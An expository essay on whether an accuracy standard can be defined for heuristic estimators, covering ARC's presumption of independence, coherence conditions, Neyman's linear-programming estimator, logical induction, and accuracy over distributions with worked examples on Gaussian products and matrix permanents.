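# Can an accuracy standard for heuristic estimators be defined when no proof is available?

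## What does a heuristic estimator do, and why is closeness to the truth not its test?

A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and some arguments about its value, and returns a best guess at that value when no proof settles it. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, posed the problem of building one, with uses for neural networks in mind. Mathematicians routinely make such guesses by hand, but nobody has yet written down their rules in a form a computer could run, and it is not obvious how to judge a proposed set of rules.

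One example of such a guess is an estimate of the number of primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N, where N is one billion. By the prime number theorem, roughly one in a billion integers of that size is prime, and the interval holds a thousand billion integers, so a sensible guess is 1,000. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, are quite confident that the true count lies between 500 and 2,000, unless the primes have some regularity that nobody has found. Proving even that loose range may require a brute-force check too long for any computer.

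### A proof checker that always returns a number

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduced the heuristic estimator by comparing it with a proof checker. A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a purported proof or disproof. If the proof or disproof is valid, the program reports that the statement is true or false accordingly. Otherwise it gives no verdict. A heuristic estimator takes an expression Y and a set of arguments and returns a number, written G(Y | arguments).

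Neither a heuristic estimator nor a proof checker comes up with its own arguments, so if an estimator receives crude arguments and returns a crude estimate, that isn't a flaw in the estimator. Unlike a proof checker, an estimator returns a default guess even when it receives no arguments. It must also combine several arguments, because no heuristic argument is final. If Alice gives a reason to think a statement is true and Bob gives a reason to think it is false, the estimator has to take both into account, whereas a single valid proof settles the question.

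Christiano and colleagues give a small example in their 2024 paper. Let Y be the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without calculating any roots, a reasonable person treats each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. That averages 4.5, so the estimate with no arguments should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. If the estimator is then given a proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 (it is enough to check that 101 lies between 10.049875² and 10.049876²), the estimate for that digit becomes 5, the other nineteen stay at 4.5, and the total rises to 90.5. A proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings the total back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the true value.

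| Digits shown to the estimator | Estimate of the sum | Distance from 78 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90 | 12 |
| 5 | 90.5 | 12.5 |
| 5, 4 | 90 | 12 |
| 5, 4, 1 | 86.5 | 8.5 |
| 5, 4, 1, 9 | 91 | 13 |
| all twenty | 78 | 0 |

An argument need not determine a digit exactly. If a rougher calculation places √101 between 10.049875 and 10.049879, its sixth decimal digit could be 5, 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate for that digit should be 6.5.

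### The presumption of independence

Treating the values 0 to 9 as equally likely for an unexamined digit is one default, but the default that matters most to ARC concerns products. If an estimator has no information about how X and Y relate, it should estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence and credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating essentially the same principle in 2012.

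The main illustration is the twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random integer up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N (ln is the natural logarithm), and so is the integer 2 above it. Calculating the probability that both are prime is extremely hard. If we presume that the two events are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get about 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² twin pairs below N. That number grows without limit as N grows. If we also presume that different pairs are independent of one another, we get probability 1 that there are infinitely many.

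The guess can be corrected. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random integer. Together with the other known corrections, this raises the estimate by about 30%.

Other corrections overturn the estimate. The same argument that makes the twin prime conjecture so plausible also predicts, for pairs (x, x + 1), about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes below N and, with probability 1, infinitely many in all. But the only such pair is (2, 3), as we see on noticing that one of any two neighbouring integers is even. Christiano and colleagues explain that the probability such an argument gives covers only chance and leaves out the possibility that somebody will spot a new relation between the quantities.

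Sometimes the relation is much harder to spot. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, presuming independence suggests about three solutions in whole numbers up to a million and infinitely many overall, but there are none. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution must arise from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all. This argument lowers the probability of a solution from 1 to 0. Researchers at ARC accept that heuristic arguments can fail like this, but they hold that a more sophisticated argument always exists that would explain the failure.

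### Why not compare the estimate with the true value?

Nobody knows the true value for many of the questions that would make an estimator worth having. A heuristic argument of a few lines predicts that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but this claim, the twin prime conjecture, was still open in early September 2026. According to 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！北大数学07级苏炜杰：很震撼* (2026), a Chinese news report, the best proved result was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 186 apart. The record had fallen from 246 in three steps within a week, the last of them by OpenAI's GPT-6.

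Christiano and colleagues sampled the 105 entries in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures. In 2022 they therefore proposed a test that doesn't use the true value. It checks whether an estimator reaches the same value as a compelling informal argument, and stays near it when someone adds misleading arguments.

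Even if an estimator is graded only on problems that somebody has solved, each answer is one fixed number. The sum of the twenty digits is 78, so the default guess of 90 has a single error, 12 too high, and there is no spread of errors to average. Averaging requires choosing a set of problems, and a different set can give a different result. This is the idea behind "accuracy over a distribution", which the same research group tried in 2024.

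Yes-or-no questions show the problem with judging an estimate by its closeness to the truth. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles its input into a string of 256 bits. Does any 256-bit input produce 256 zeros? If the output bits behave like independent fair coin tosses, each of the 2^256 inputs has a 2^−256 chance of producing all zeros, and the chance that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, an estimate of 0.63 is off by either 0.37 or 0.63. Someone who answered "yes" for no reason might be exactly right, but it would be odd to call that the better estimate.

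In the digit example, luck can make an estimate more or less accurate. After four proofs the estimate is 91, further from 78 than it was at the start, though the estimator has made no mistake. A rule that gave every unseen digit the value 3.9 would produce exactly 78 with no arguments at all, though nothing about decimal digits justifies choosing 3.9.

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues considered requiring heuristic estimators to satisfy "monotonic improvement", which means that adding an argument should never move the estimate further from the true value. They left this requirement out because they do not expect any estimator to meet it, however good it is. In their example, A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, with nothing to favour either value, so the estimate of A + B + C starts at 0. A proof that A = 1 should then raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C both happen to be −1, the true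 sum is −1, and a valid proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2.

### Cherry-picked arguments

So far the harm has been accidental, but someone who chooses which arguments to submit can cause it deliberately. Nine of the twenty digits are 5 or more. Submitting proofs of only those nine values raises the estimate from 90 to 109.5, and submitting proofs of only the other eleven lowers it to 58.5, even though every proof is correct. Christiano and colleagues raised the general case in 2024 with an argument that computes all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones. They left open whether an estimator should return the inflated total or be responsible for detecting the selection.

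Giving an estimator more arguments does not necessarily offset bias in how they were selected. Take an infinite sum with terms +1/x^s or −1/x^s for x = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where the signs look random and s lies between 1/2 and 1. The sum almost certainly converges to a finite value, but its positive terms alone add up to infinity, and its negative terms alone add up to negative infinity. So however many terms the estimator has already been given, someone can push its estimate as high or as low as they like with correct calculations, by choosing which terms to compute next.

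Letting two opposed advocates take turns doesn't help either. If a third of the numerators are +2 and the rest are −1, they still average zero. But if one advocate reveals a +2 each turn and the other a −1, the estimator sees equal numbers of each, even though the +2s are rarer. Its estimate then grows without bound while the true sum stays finite. Even a proof that the quantity lies between −1 and 1 is not enough, since Christiano and colleagues construct a quantity with those bounds for which selected arguments can move the estimate back and forth forever between values near −1 and near 1. They think the problem is probably confined to badly behaved quantities like these. If it affected arbitrary ones, they write, that would call the entire project into question.

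ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* responds to cherry-picking by scoring the argument instead of the estimate. The score adds up, in bits, how many of the argument's steps worked out for no apparent reason and how surprising the result remains given the argument. This favours a short argument that explains a total over a long one that calculates only part of it. Such scoring would help people search for good arguments, but it would not stop a bad argument from misleading an estimator.

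### The six conditions of 2022

A large error, then, may be no fault of the estimator's. What one can check without the true value is whether the estimator's outputs fit together, and the 2022 report by Christiano and colleagues proposes six conditions of that kind:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant, whatever the arguments.
- Estimates are linear. With the same arguments throughout, the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
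- The estimator respects proofs. Anyone who can prove that X is at least zero can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at zero or above, no matter what other arguments come with it.
- An argument that is irrelevant to X leaves the estimate of X alone.
- Repeating the arguments or changing their order makes no difference.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

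The conditions on irrelevant arguments and on independence are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason to think". The others are exact, and together they imply further properties. For instance, if X and Y can be proved equal, linearity and respect for proofs guarantee that some argument makes their estimates equal.

The conditions can reveal a fault in a simple estimator. Suppose it accepts only proofs that X lies between two bounds, and its estimate is the midpoint of the tightest bounds anyone has proved. Its estimates stay within the proved bounds and don't depend on the order of the proofs. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. A good estimator would give 1/2 for each and 1/4 for their product AB, but the midpoint estimator gives 1/2 for AB because the only provable bounds on AB are 0 and 1.

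The midpoint estimator also returns 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Whatever A and B are, exactly one of the four products equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so their sum is provably 1, and the estimator returns 1 for it. But linearity requires the estimate of the sum to equal the sum of the four estimates, which is 2. We can see this contradiction without knowing the value of A or B.

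## Can coherence stand in for closeness to the truth?

The midpoint estimator fails because its outputs contradict one another, but an estimator can avoid contradictions and still make poor guesses. Two of the 2022 conditions, linearity and respect for proofs, are exact enough to build an algorithm around. Eric Neyman, one of the researchers who proposed them, built one in chapter 9 of his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024).

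### An algorithm that satisfies both conditions

Neyman works with boolean circuits, which take a string of bits and output 0 or 1. The quantity to estimate is the fraction of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1. Here, linearity requires the estimate for a circuit to be the average of the estimates for the two circuits made by fixing one input bit at 0 and at 1. Respect for proofs applies to any proved linear inequality, such as an upper bound of 1/2 on one circuit's fraction. It doesn't apply to every proved fact. A guess of 1/2 is still reasonable after a proof that the fraction is either below 1/3 or above 2/3.

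The algorithm has four steps:

1. Check each argument, keep the valid proofs of linear inequalities, and discard everything else.
2. Add the equations that must hold between circuits that come from the same original by fixing different bits, such as the averaging rule above.
3. Use linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to find numbers that satisfy the whole list. A solution always exists, because the true fractions are one.
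4. Extend those numbers to the circuit in question. Each input gets a score, which is a sum of weights, one for every pattern of fixed bits that the input matches. The estimate is the average score.

Suppose there are proofs that a circuit outputs 1 on 70% of all inputs, on 90% of those whose first bit is 1, and on 90% of those whose second bit is 1. The algorithm reproduces all three figures by giving every input 0.3, plus 0.4 if its first bit is 1 and another 0.4 if its second bit is 1. For inputs whose first bit is 0, the estimate is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The average of 0.5 and 0.9 is 0.7, as linearity requires.

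For inputs that start with two 1s, however, the estimate is 1.1, which is impossible because the fraction can't exceed 1. A proof that this fraction is at most 1 would correct the estimate, but someone would have to supply such a proof for each case. Neyman proved that no polynomial-time estimator can satisfy both conditions and always stay between 0 and 1 unless P = PP, which would mean that a fast algorithm exists for counting the solutions of any logic formula.

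The proof uses formulas with k clauses, each of which joins three variables, some of them negated, with "or". It treats the choice of which variables to negate as extra input bits. A clause fails only when all three of its terms are false, so a short proof shows that (7/8)^k of all cases satisfy the formula. Eight more short proofs per clause show that the formula is false wherever that clause fails. If no estimate can be negative, estimates that average 0 must all be 0, so the estimator gives exactly 0 to every case where the formula is false. It gives at most 1 to each of the others, and since the overall average must be (7/8)^k, it gives each of them exactly 1. The estimator would therefore correctly count the solutions of every such formula.

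### Where the proofs leave room

The algorithm can do well when it is given good arguments. Neyman generated ten thousand random formulas with ten variables and five clauses. For each variable, it is easy to prove the average fraction over all formulas that negate that variable in the same places. Given those proofs, the algorithm makes the same estimates as a linear regression, and these explained 78% of the variance in the true fractions.

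But when the proofs allow many solutions, the algorithm returns whichever one the solver finds, and Neyman calls its estimates "in some sense arbitrary". An obvious fix is to take the centre of the region that contains all the solutions. With three circuits and no information about them, this gives a sensible estimate of 1/2 for each.

We now add a fourth circuit, which outputs 1 exactly when the other three all do. Its fraction can't exceed any of theirs, and it must be at least their sum minus 2. Both facts hold for any three circuits, so they carry no information about the first one. Yet the estimate for the first circuit moves from 1/2 to 14/25. If the three fractions are all 0.6, the fourth can be anything from 0 to 0.6, but if they are all 0.4, it can only be between 0 and 0.4. The higher values therefore take up more of the region and move its centre towards them.

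The 2022 condition on irrelevant arguments should rule this out, but Neyman also found that condition hard to state precisely. ARC still describes linearity and respect for proofs as having "stood the test of time", but it lacks a further condition that would exclude unreasonable estimators like these.

### The principle of unpredictable errors

One candidate comes from Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian who expects tomorrow's evidence to raise a belief should raise it today, and so should never expect new evidence to move a belief in a particular direction. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues applied this idea to heuristic estimators as the principle of unpredictable errors, which says that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

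In probability theory, the corresponding fact is a theorem, the law of iterated expectations. If H′ is some information about Y, and H is the same information plus more, then

E[ E[Y | H] | H′ ] = E[Y | H′].

For example, the expected total of two dice is 7. After the first die lands, the expected total will be 4.5, 5.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8.5 or 9.5, and those six values average 7.

Iterated estimation puts arguments in place of information. If the arguments Π′ are among the arguments Π, then

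G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example of the twenty digits, the estimate is 90.5 given only the proof for √101, and 90 given the proof for √102 as well. With only the first proof, the estimator should also give 90.5 as its estimate of the two-proof estimate. The second proof appears inside the expression G(Y | Π), so an estimator could use it there and output 90, but the condition forbids this. Neyman grants that this restriction is a reason for scepticism, but defends it by arguing that an estimator should use only the arguments it receives.

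Iterated estimation is a requirement on how an estimator guesses, and its justification is much weaker than that of the corresponding law for dice. The law for dice holds because there are six possible outcomes to average over. The digit for √102 can only be 4, so iterated estimation can't be a theorem about averages in the same way.

Error orthogonality asks for more. For any expressions X and Y, and any sets of arguments Π₁ and Π₂ that are both contained in Π,

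G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is the estimate of another quantity, X. If the guess at their product were positive, the estimate of Y would tend to be too low when the estimate of X is high. Adding a small multiple of the X estimate would then improve the Y estimate, and the estimator should already have done so.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this by letting Y be the sum of the twenty digits and X the digit for √101. Suppose that the estimates of X and Y both use the proof for √101, while the outer estimator has no arguments and so no access to the digit. Whatever the digit is, the estimate of Y already includes it. The only error left comes from the other nineteen digits, and the best guess for that error is 0, so the outer estimate of the product is also 0.

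The restriction on the arguments matters. If the outer estimator has the proof for √101 but the two inner estimates are made without it, the inner estimates are 90 for Y and 4.5 for X, while the outer estimator puts Y at 90.5. It therefore estimates the product as (90.5 − 90) × 4.5 = 2.25. This doesn't indicate a fault in the inner estimate of Y, because that estimate was made without the proof. The estimate of the product is also positive if only the estimate of X uses the proof, because a high digit raises both that estimate and the true sum. In that case it is 8.25 if all ten digits are equally likely.

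### Why these conditions don't settle the matter

An estimator might satisfy iterated estimation through a special rule. It could check whether the expression has the form G(Y | Π), where Π includes the estimator's own arguments Π′, and if so return G(Y | Π′). Christiano and colleagues don't want an estimator to have such a rule. They want the property to follow from how it handles expressions in general, just as a proof checker should have no special rule for statements about proof checkers.

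Nobody has shown whether this trick is compatible with the older conditions, and Christiano and colleagues leave the question open. The special answer for G(Y | Π) would have to be consistent with the estimate of every sum containing that expression and with every inequality anyone proves about it. These requirements may rule the trick out, or a small modification may let any estimator that satisfies linearity and respect for proofs pass the new tests too.

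Their other objection is that the conditions don't help anyone design an estimator. Even the simplest equation that follows from them contains the estimator's code, so it doesn't determine the estimates for simple inputs such as a single unknown digit. An estimator that assumed 3.9 for every unseen digit could satisfy iterated estimation as well as one that assumed 4.5. Its estimate would start at 78, and it would predict that the estimate would still be 78 after one more proof. A Bayesian with an odd prior about digits is coherent in the same way.

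An estimator that returned 0 for every expression would satisfy iterated estimation, error orthogonality, and all of the 2022 conditions except the one about constants. This seems to me the most serious problem with using coherence as the standard.

### Logical induction and the track record

The actual digits would favour 4.5 over 3.9. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses that kind of evidence. It deals with logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that logic already determines but nobody has worked out. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Since 1 + 1 = 2 implies every theorem of arithmetic, a perfectly coherent reasoner would have to be certain of them all.

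Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, while a slow deductive process publishes theorems. Traders are strategies that a polynomial-time program can produce, and their orders must vary continuously with the prices.

Each day, a trader's holdings have one value for every assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. For example, if the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the proof appeared, gain 50 cents on each. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists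 for any deductive process.

Incoherent prices are one thing that traders can exploit. Suppose that a theorem says at least one of two sentences is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever learns which sentence is true. But traders can also profit from a bad record. Take a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a polynomial-time program can write down and that are each provable or disprovable. Let Pᵢ(φᵢ) be the price of the i-th sentence on day i, and let Tᵢ be 1 if it is true and 0 if not. Choose weights wᵢ between 0 and 1, with an infinite total, by an efficient rule that may depend continuously on the prices. The market's bias up to day n is

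Σ wᵢ (Pᵢ(φᵢ) − Tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, with both sums running from i = 1 to n.

The theorem is that this bias has 0 as a limit point, so it comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. If it converges, it converges to 0. Calibration is a special case. If the weights pick out sentences priced between 75 and 85 cents, and the share of those sentences that are true converges, its limit is between 75% and 85%.

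The theorem guarantees only a limit point because truths can come in clusters. Garrabrant and colleagues describe blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. The sentences in each block are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of π too remote to compute. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence, but after a billion true ones in a row the market's record looks badly biased. The bias converges to 0 if the selected sentences are spaced widely enough for a program to work out each answer before the next price is due.

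A logical inductor can't stick to 3.9 forever, either. If the digits in a sequence are too hard to predict and each value turns up a tenth of the time, its price for "the n-th digit is a 7" tends to 10% as n grows. The same holds for the other values, so the expected digit tends to 4.5. Its expectations also become linear, meaning that the gap between the two sides of the equation tends to 0. A theorem called "No Expected Net Update" is the counterpart to iterated estimation. It shows that, as the days pass, a logical inductor's expectation of its own later prices comes to match its present ones.

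That last result is relevant to the special-casing objection because the definition of a logical inductor has no special clause for questions about the inductor itself. Its trust in its later prices follows from the same rule against exploitation as its other properties, which is how Christiano and colleagues want iterated estimation to arise.

### Why ARC's problem remains

These guarantees concern what happens eventually, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on convergence speed are poor. They also prove that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are replaced on any finite number of days. So the criterion doesn't constrain the price of a particular sentence today, and it can't be used to judge whether 90.5 is the right estimate given one proof about √101.

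The two approaches also use different evidence. Christiano and colleagues describe logical induction as inductive, because it gives more weight to algorithms that have done well so far, and their own aim as deductive. *Logical Induction* compares a logical inductor to G. H. Hardy, who tried to verify the mathematical claims that Srinivasa Ramanujan produced, often without proofs. After enough of the claims had checked out, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one without following the reasoning behind it. ARC wants an algorithm that could work out what Ramanujan's reasons for a single claim imply, even if he had never made a claim before.

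Logical induction therefore shows that an algorithm can meet a precise standard for guesses about mathematics, but that standard applies to an endless sequence of guesses. Christiano and colleagues looked for a standard that applies at a fixed moment, and turned to averaging an estimator's errors over a set of problems chosen in advance.

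## Does averaging the error over many problems give a workable standard?

Averaging over many problems rules out the estimator that assumed 3.9 for every unseen digit. If the digits 0 to 9 are equally common in the chosen problems, 3.9 is too low by 0.6 on average, while 4.5 has an average error of zero. Christiano and colleagues use such an average in their second version of the principle of unpredictable errors. The average replaces the estimator's guess about its own output, which iterated estimation relied on.

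### Accuracy over a distribution

Choose a distribution of expressions Y and a predictor X, meaning a quantity, usually easy to compute, that carries some information about Y. An estimator f is accurate for X over that distribution if

E[ (Y − f(Y)) × X ] = 0,

where E is the average over the distribution. If X is the constant 1, the condition requires only that f have the right mean. "Multiaccuracy" is accuracy for several predictors at once, and "self-accuracy" is accuracy with f's own output as the predictor.

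In a toy case from the 2024 paper, the expressions have the form 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3c₂ omits the first term, so its error is 2c₁. Both this error and its product with 3c₂ average zero, so the estimator has the right mean and is self-accurate. But the product of the error and c₁ averages 2, so the estimator isn't accurate for c₁.

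The failure also shows how to fix the estimator. Adding a multiple of X to f reduces the mean squared error most when the coefficient is E[(Y − f(Y))X] / E[X²]. Here the coefficient is 2, and adding 2c₁ gives the exact value. An estimator is accurate for X exactly when this coefficient is zero.

An estimator that always returns 0, which satisfied nearly all the coherence conditions, also has the right mean in this example and is self-accurate. Only the predictors c₁ and c₂ reveal its inaccuracy, so how strict the standard is depends on which predictors it includes.

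To apply the definition to heuristic estimators, Christiano and colleagues treat an argument as a program that the estimator runs on each Y. Each predictor on the list must have a short argument that makes the estimator accurate for that predictor, whatever other arguments the estimator is given. "Short" means that the program takes at most polynomially longer than computing the predictor, since without this limit it could simply calculate Y. An estimator given the arguments for two predictors must therefore combine them into one estimate that is accurate for both.

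Linear regression always yields such a merge by finding the weighted sum of the predictors with the smallest mean squared error. Adding a multiple of any predictor to this sum gives another weighted sum, which can't have a smaller error, so the merge is accurate for every predictor. Adding a multiple of the merge itself also gives another weighted sum, so the merge is self-accurate too. No other weighted sum of the predictors is accurate for all of them. It is an open question whether an algorithm can find the weights quickly.

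### Products of normal variables

The first test problem in the paper is to estimate the average product of n normal variables with mean zero, given their covariances. Linearity tells an estimator how to handle sums, so products are where the difficulty lies. An exact formula has existed since 1918. Pair off the variables in every possible way, multiply the covariances of the pairs in each pairing, and add up the results. Four variables have three pairings:

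- a = cov(1,2) × cov(3,4)
- b = cov(1,3) × cov(2,4)
- c = cov(1,4) × cov(2,3)

The answer Y is a + b + c. With twenty variables the sum already has 654,729,075 terms, so partial sums are natural predictors.

Let the covariances be independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each pairing's product then has mean 0 and mean square 1, and the products of different pairings are uncorrelated. So the average product of two partial sums is the number of pairings they share.

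Suppose one argument computes a + b and another computes b + c. Each covers two pairings, and they share one, so the regression weights satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. Both weights are 2/3, and the merged estimate is

(2/3)a + (4/3)b + (2/3)c.

Its mean squared error is 1/3. Either partial sum alone has a mean squared error of 1, and so does their plain total, which counts b twice. In general, if two predictors cover s pairings each and share k of them, each gets weight s/(s + k). This weight falls from 1 when the predictors share no pairings to 1/2 when they are identical.

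With four variables, anyone can count the overlap by eye. But a predictor can cover a huge number of pairings with little computation. If we split forty variables into ten groups of four and allow only pairings within groups, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pairings, yet their sum is a product of ten brackets with three terms each. Christiano and colleagues call a compact recipe of this kind a pairing structure. For larger n, nobody could list all the pairings in two such structures to compare them.

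### Why the overlap is hard to count

Theorem 4.9 of the paper shows that computing the overlap of two pairing structures is #P-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every counting problem in which a proposed solution is easy to check, such as counting the solutions of a logic formula.

The proof turns a 3-SAT formula, whose clauses each join three terms with "or", into two pairing structures. Each occurrence of a logical variable in a clause gets its own four normal variables. One pairing of these four represents "true" and another represents "false".

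The first structure forces all occurrences of the same logical variable to agree, so it contains one pairing for each assignment of truth values. The second allows the seven of eight settings that satisfy each clause, but it treats clauses separately, so on its own it would let a variable be true in one clause and false in another. A pairing that belongs to both structures is consistent and satisfies every clause, so the number of shared pairings equals the number of solutions.

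The pairings in each structure are easy to count separately, so anyone could compute the overlap from the exact regression weights. A polynomial-time method for finding the weights would therefore reveal whether any given formula has a solution. That would prove P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

The theorem covers only weighted sums of the predictors. A more complicated formula might still be accurate for both, and Christiano and colleagues had not ruled that out when they published in October 2024. They conjectured that it can't be done:

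- Under Conjecture 4.10, no polynomial-time algorithm can take any two pairing structures and produce an efficient estimator that has the right mean, is self-accurate and is accurate for both partial sums.
- Under Conjecture 4.11, no polynomial-time heuristic estimator can be self-accurate and accurate for the partial sums of all pairing structures.

Conjecture 4.11 is somewhat stronger, because the argument that comes with each predictor could contain advice on how to merge it with others. Christiano and colleagues expect that an estimator would need such advice for every pair of predictors, which is too much for a short argument to hold. Both conjectures would be false if solutions to logic formulas could be counted in polynomial time, since the overlaps would then be easy to count. So any proof must either assume or establish that such counting is hard.

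### Settling for an approximate merge

Exact accuracy may be too strict a standard. Christiano and colleagues also define approximate accuracy, which requires that the best multiple of X to add to the estimator be small compared with the estimator itself.

Estimating the regression weights by drawing random sets of covariances can take exponentially many draws. For example, the square of a product of twenty standard normal variables averages 1 but has a variance of about 3.5 billion. The algorithm instead draws random pairings from one structure, checks what fraction also belong to the other, and runs the regression on these estimated overlaps.

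Theorem 4.15 guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the result is accurate to within a tolerance ε for all m predictors and for itself. The expected number of samples is at most proportional to

m²(m² + ln(1/δ)) / (ε²σ⁴).

The running time includes a factor of 1/σ⁴, where σ is the smallest singular value of the predictors' correlation matrix. This is a problem when predictors are near-duplicates, because σ then approaches zero. For a + b and b + c, the correlation and σ are both 1/2, so the factor is only 16. If two structures contain a million pairings each and share all but one, σ is one millionth and the factor is 10²⁴. Since pairing structures can contain exponentially many pairings, the running time can be exponential.

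Ridge regression, a variant that penalises large weights, would probably remove the dependence on σ, but Christiano and colleagues believe the merged estimate might then no longer be approximately self-accurate. They require self-accuracy because the permitted error grows with the size of the estimator's outputs. Without this requirement, an estimator that returned enormous random numbers could count as approximately accurate for every predictor on the list. ARC wrote in 2024 that it did not know how to merge these estimates even approximately, but it was not confident that this is impossible.

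### The permanent

In the second test problem, the regression weights are easy to compute, but the estimates they produce are problematic. The permanent of a square matrix is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Computing permanents is #P-hard even if all entries are 0 or 1.

Christiano and colleagues consider three estimates, each based on a different presumption of independence:

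- The row estimate picks a random entry from each row and ignores the rule that the columns must differ. The average product is 1.5 × 3.5 = 5.25, and a 2 × 2 permanent has two products, so the estimate is 10.5.
- The column estimate does the same with columns, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.
- The matrix estimate picks both entries from anywhere in the matrix, which gives 2 × 2.5² = 12.5.

For 2 × 2 matrices with independent standard normal entries, the regression formula reduces to row + column − matrix + 1/2. It gives 10.5 for the example, close to the true value of 10. But the merged estimate can be badly wrong, as it is for the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (0, 0).

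| | Rows (1, 2), (3, 4) | Rows (4, 0), (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| True permanent | 10 | 0 |
| Row estimate | 10.5 | 0 |
| Column estimate | 12 | 0 |
| Matrix estimate | 12.5 | 2 |
| Regression merge | 10.5 | −1.5 |
| Row × column / matrix | 10.08 | 0 |

A matrix with no negative entries can't have a negative permanent, so −1.5 is impossible. Christiano and colleagues don't expect every first estimate to be sensible, but they want the estimator to correct a bad one when given an argument that the value is impossible, as respect for proofs requires.

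The obvious correction is to replace every negative estimate for a non-negative matrix with 0, which brings each of those estimates closer to the true permanent. But this only raises estimates, so the average estimate rises above the average permanent. The standard therefore rejects an estimator that is never worse than the original and sometimes better, which seems a more serious fault than the negative estimates.

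Christiano and colleagues suggest one could perhaps restore accuracy by returning a single constant for all non-negative matrices and adjusting the regression for the rest. They reject this as artificial because it discards all three estimates in exactly the cases that needed the correction.

They find a multiplicative merge more natural for non-negative matrices. It starts with the matrix estimate of 12.5. Requiring the entries to come from different rows changes this to the row estimate of 10.5, a correction factor of 10.5/12.5 = 0.84. Requiring different columns instead gives the column estimate of 12, a factor of 12/12.5 = 0.96. If we presume the two corrections are independent, we can apply both, which gives 12.5 × 0.84 × 0.96 = 10.08. This is the same as multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the matrix estimate.

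The multiplicative merge never gives a negative estimate for a non-negative matrix, but it is not accurate in the technical sense. If its estimate for the all-zero matrix is counted as 0, it averages about 0.41 over the sixteen 2 × 2 matrices of zeros and ones, while the true average is 0.5. Over matrices with normal entries, it is not well defined, because the matrix estimate can be zero when the other two are not. Christiano and colleagues also tried a version in which the matrix estimate never picks the same entry twice. It came closer to self-accuracy on matrices of zeros and ones but did not reach it.

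### Which distribution?

A defender of accuracy could reply that the regression merge was never meant for non-negative matrices. A 2 × 2 matrix with normal entries has a 1 in 16 chance of having no negative entry, and a 10 × 10 matrix has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance. Errors on such rare matrices hardly affect the average.

But this reply makes the choice of distribution decisive. For the 10 × 10 matrix of all ones, the row and column estimates both equal the true permanent, 3,628,800, but their regression merge is about 7.25 million, almost twice the right answer. The regression weights come from matrices with normal entries, where the two estimates are almost uncorrelated, so regression nearly adds them. A distribution of positive matrices would give different weights.

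The same problem affects the digits. If the chosen set of problems is the twenty digits in the running example, the arbitrary guess of 3.9 matches their mean and 4.5 does not.

Christiano and colleagues call the seemingly arbitrary choice of distribution perhaps the greatest limitation of the approach. They want an estimator to rely on what its arguments establish, without assuming a background population of problems. They conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality, but had no replacement that satisfied them.

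Only part of their case is proved. Exact linear merges of the partial sums are #P-hard to compute, and the multiplicative merge fails the accuracy conditions. The claim that every other kind of exact merge is also intractable is a conjecture. Their objection to the patched permanent estimator is a judgement about what counts as natural, and someone who cared only about average error could accept the patch.

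### The best efficient estimator

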